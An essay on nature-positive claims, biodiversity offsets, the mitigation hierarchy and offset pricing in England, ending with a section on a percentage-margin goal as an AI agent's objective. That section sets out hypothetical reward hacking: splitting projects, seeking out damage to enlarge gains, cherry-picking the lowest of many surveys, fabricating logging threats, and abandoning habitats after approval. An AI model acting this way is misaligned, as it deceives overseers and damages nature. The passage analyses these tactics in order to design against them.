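Conservationists disagree about whether nature-positive claims weaken the duty to avoid damage. Under the usual order, the mitigation hierarchy, a company first avoids harm, then reduces it, then repairs the site, and offsets only what is left. Maron and colleagues defended this order in *'Nature positive' must incorporate, not undermine, the mitigation hierarchy* (2024). A company that skips it could pay for an attractive forest in one country while its suppliers clear one in another. The opposite worry is that a strict rule excludes most of what companies could do. A food manufacturer may not know which fields its soya came from, so it can't match each loss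 with an equivalent gain, but its money could still restore land.

These positions are compatible if companies report compensation for their own damage separately from contributions to wider recovery, rather than combining them in a single net figure where the contributions can cancel out the damage.

Whether offsets discourage avoidance also depends on their price. The review by Maron and colleagues cites evidence that the prospect of paying for offsets has sometimes led developers to avoid damage or cancel projects early. If a builder could save 5 units of habitat by redesigning an estate for £100,000, redesigning would be cheaper than buying replacements at £30,000 each, which would cost £150,000. At £15,000 each, the replacements would cost only £75,000, so destroying the habitat would be cheaper. England's reforms may lower prices. According to Gowling WLG's *Biodiversity net gain three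 key policy updates*, the government plans to judge the distance between a development and its offsets by 48 nature-recovery areas instead of by 337 planning authorities and natural landscape areas, so developers will be able to buy from many more sellers without a penalty.

Common measurements should make pledges easier to compare. On 13 October 2026 the Nature Positive Initiative (2026) published its State of Nature indicators and metrics, with guidance on using them and a technical report. Companies in industries including farming, mining and finance tested draft metrics for land in 2025. The Initiative also sent the Yerevan conference a paper on how the metrics fit the Kunming-Montreal framework's own monitoring.

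The metrics are too new for anyone to have evaluated their effect. They should make it harder for a company to invent a flattering measure, but a company that uses them voluntarily still decides which sites to include and what to promise, and it may also do the measuring. For example, a mining company could report accurate gains at three restored quarries and leave out the fourth.

### A percentage margin as an AI objective

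A goal of "10 per cent more than before" is bounded for each project, but nothing limits the number of projects. An AI agent planning estates like the builder's could cover 600 hectares with 100 of them and meet the goal every time. If its reward were the total number of units gained, it would have a reason to seek out damage, because a 10 per cent margin is 4 units when 40 are destroyed and 40 units when 400 are destroyed. People would have to cap the total damage separately.

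The agent could also exploit random measurement error. Suppose careful surveys of the builder's grassland average 40 units, with a standard deviation of 5. An agent that commissions ten surveys and submits the lowest will get a baseline of about 32 on average, without anyone making a false statement. The requirement then falls to about 35.5 units, so the 38.4 units of new grassland pass without the farm. A human developer might do this once, but an agent that manages thousands of sites could do it at every one, and the errors would no longer cancel out across sites. Having someone else commission a single survey before the agent starts planning removes this option.

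Forecast baselines are even riskier with an agent that can act in the world, because the agent could create the threat it is rewarded for removing. It might buy the logging rights to a safe forest, announce plans to log it, and then claim credit for leaving the trees standing. Tying the baseline to measured trends, as Gordon and colleagues recommend, would stop a single false threat but not an agent large enough to shift the trend. A fixed baseline gives no credit for removing false threats, but it also gives none for saving a forest that really was about to be cut down.

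Finally, an agent that is rewarded when a council approves the plan has no reason to make sure the orchids grow. Rewarding the agent only after independent inspectors have found the habitat would give it a reason, but it would then have to remain responsible for the site until the habitat matures. Many woods take more than 30 years to mature, so a one-off task with a modest margin would become a long-term one.
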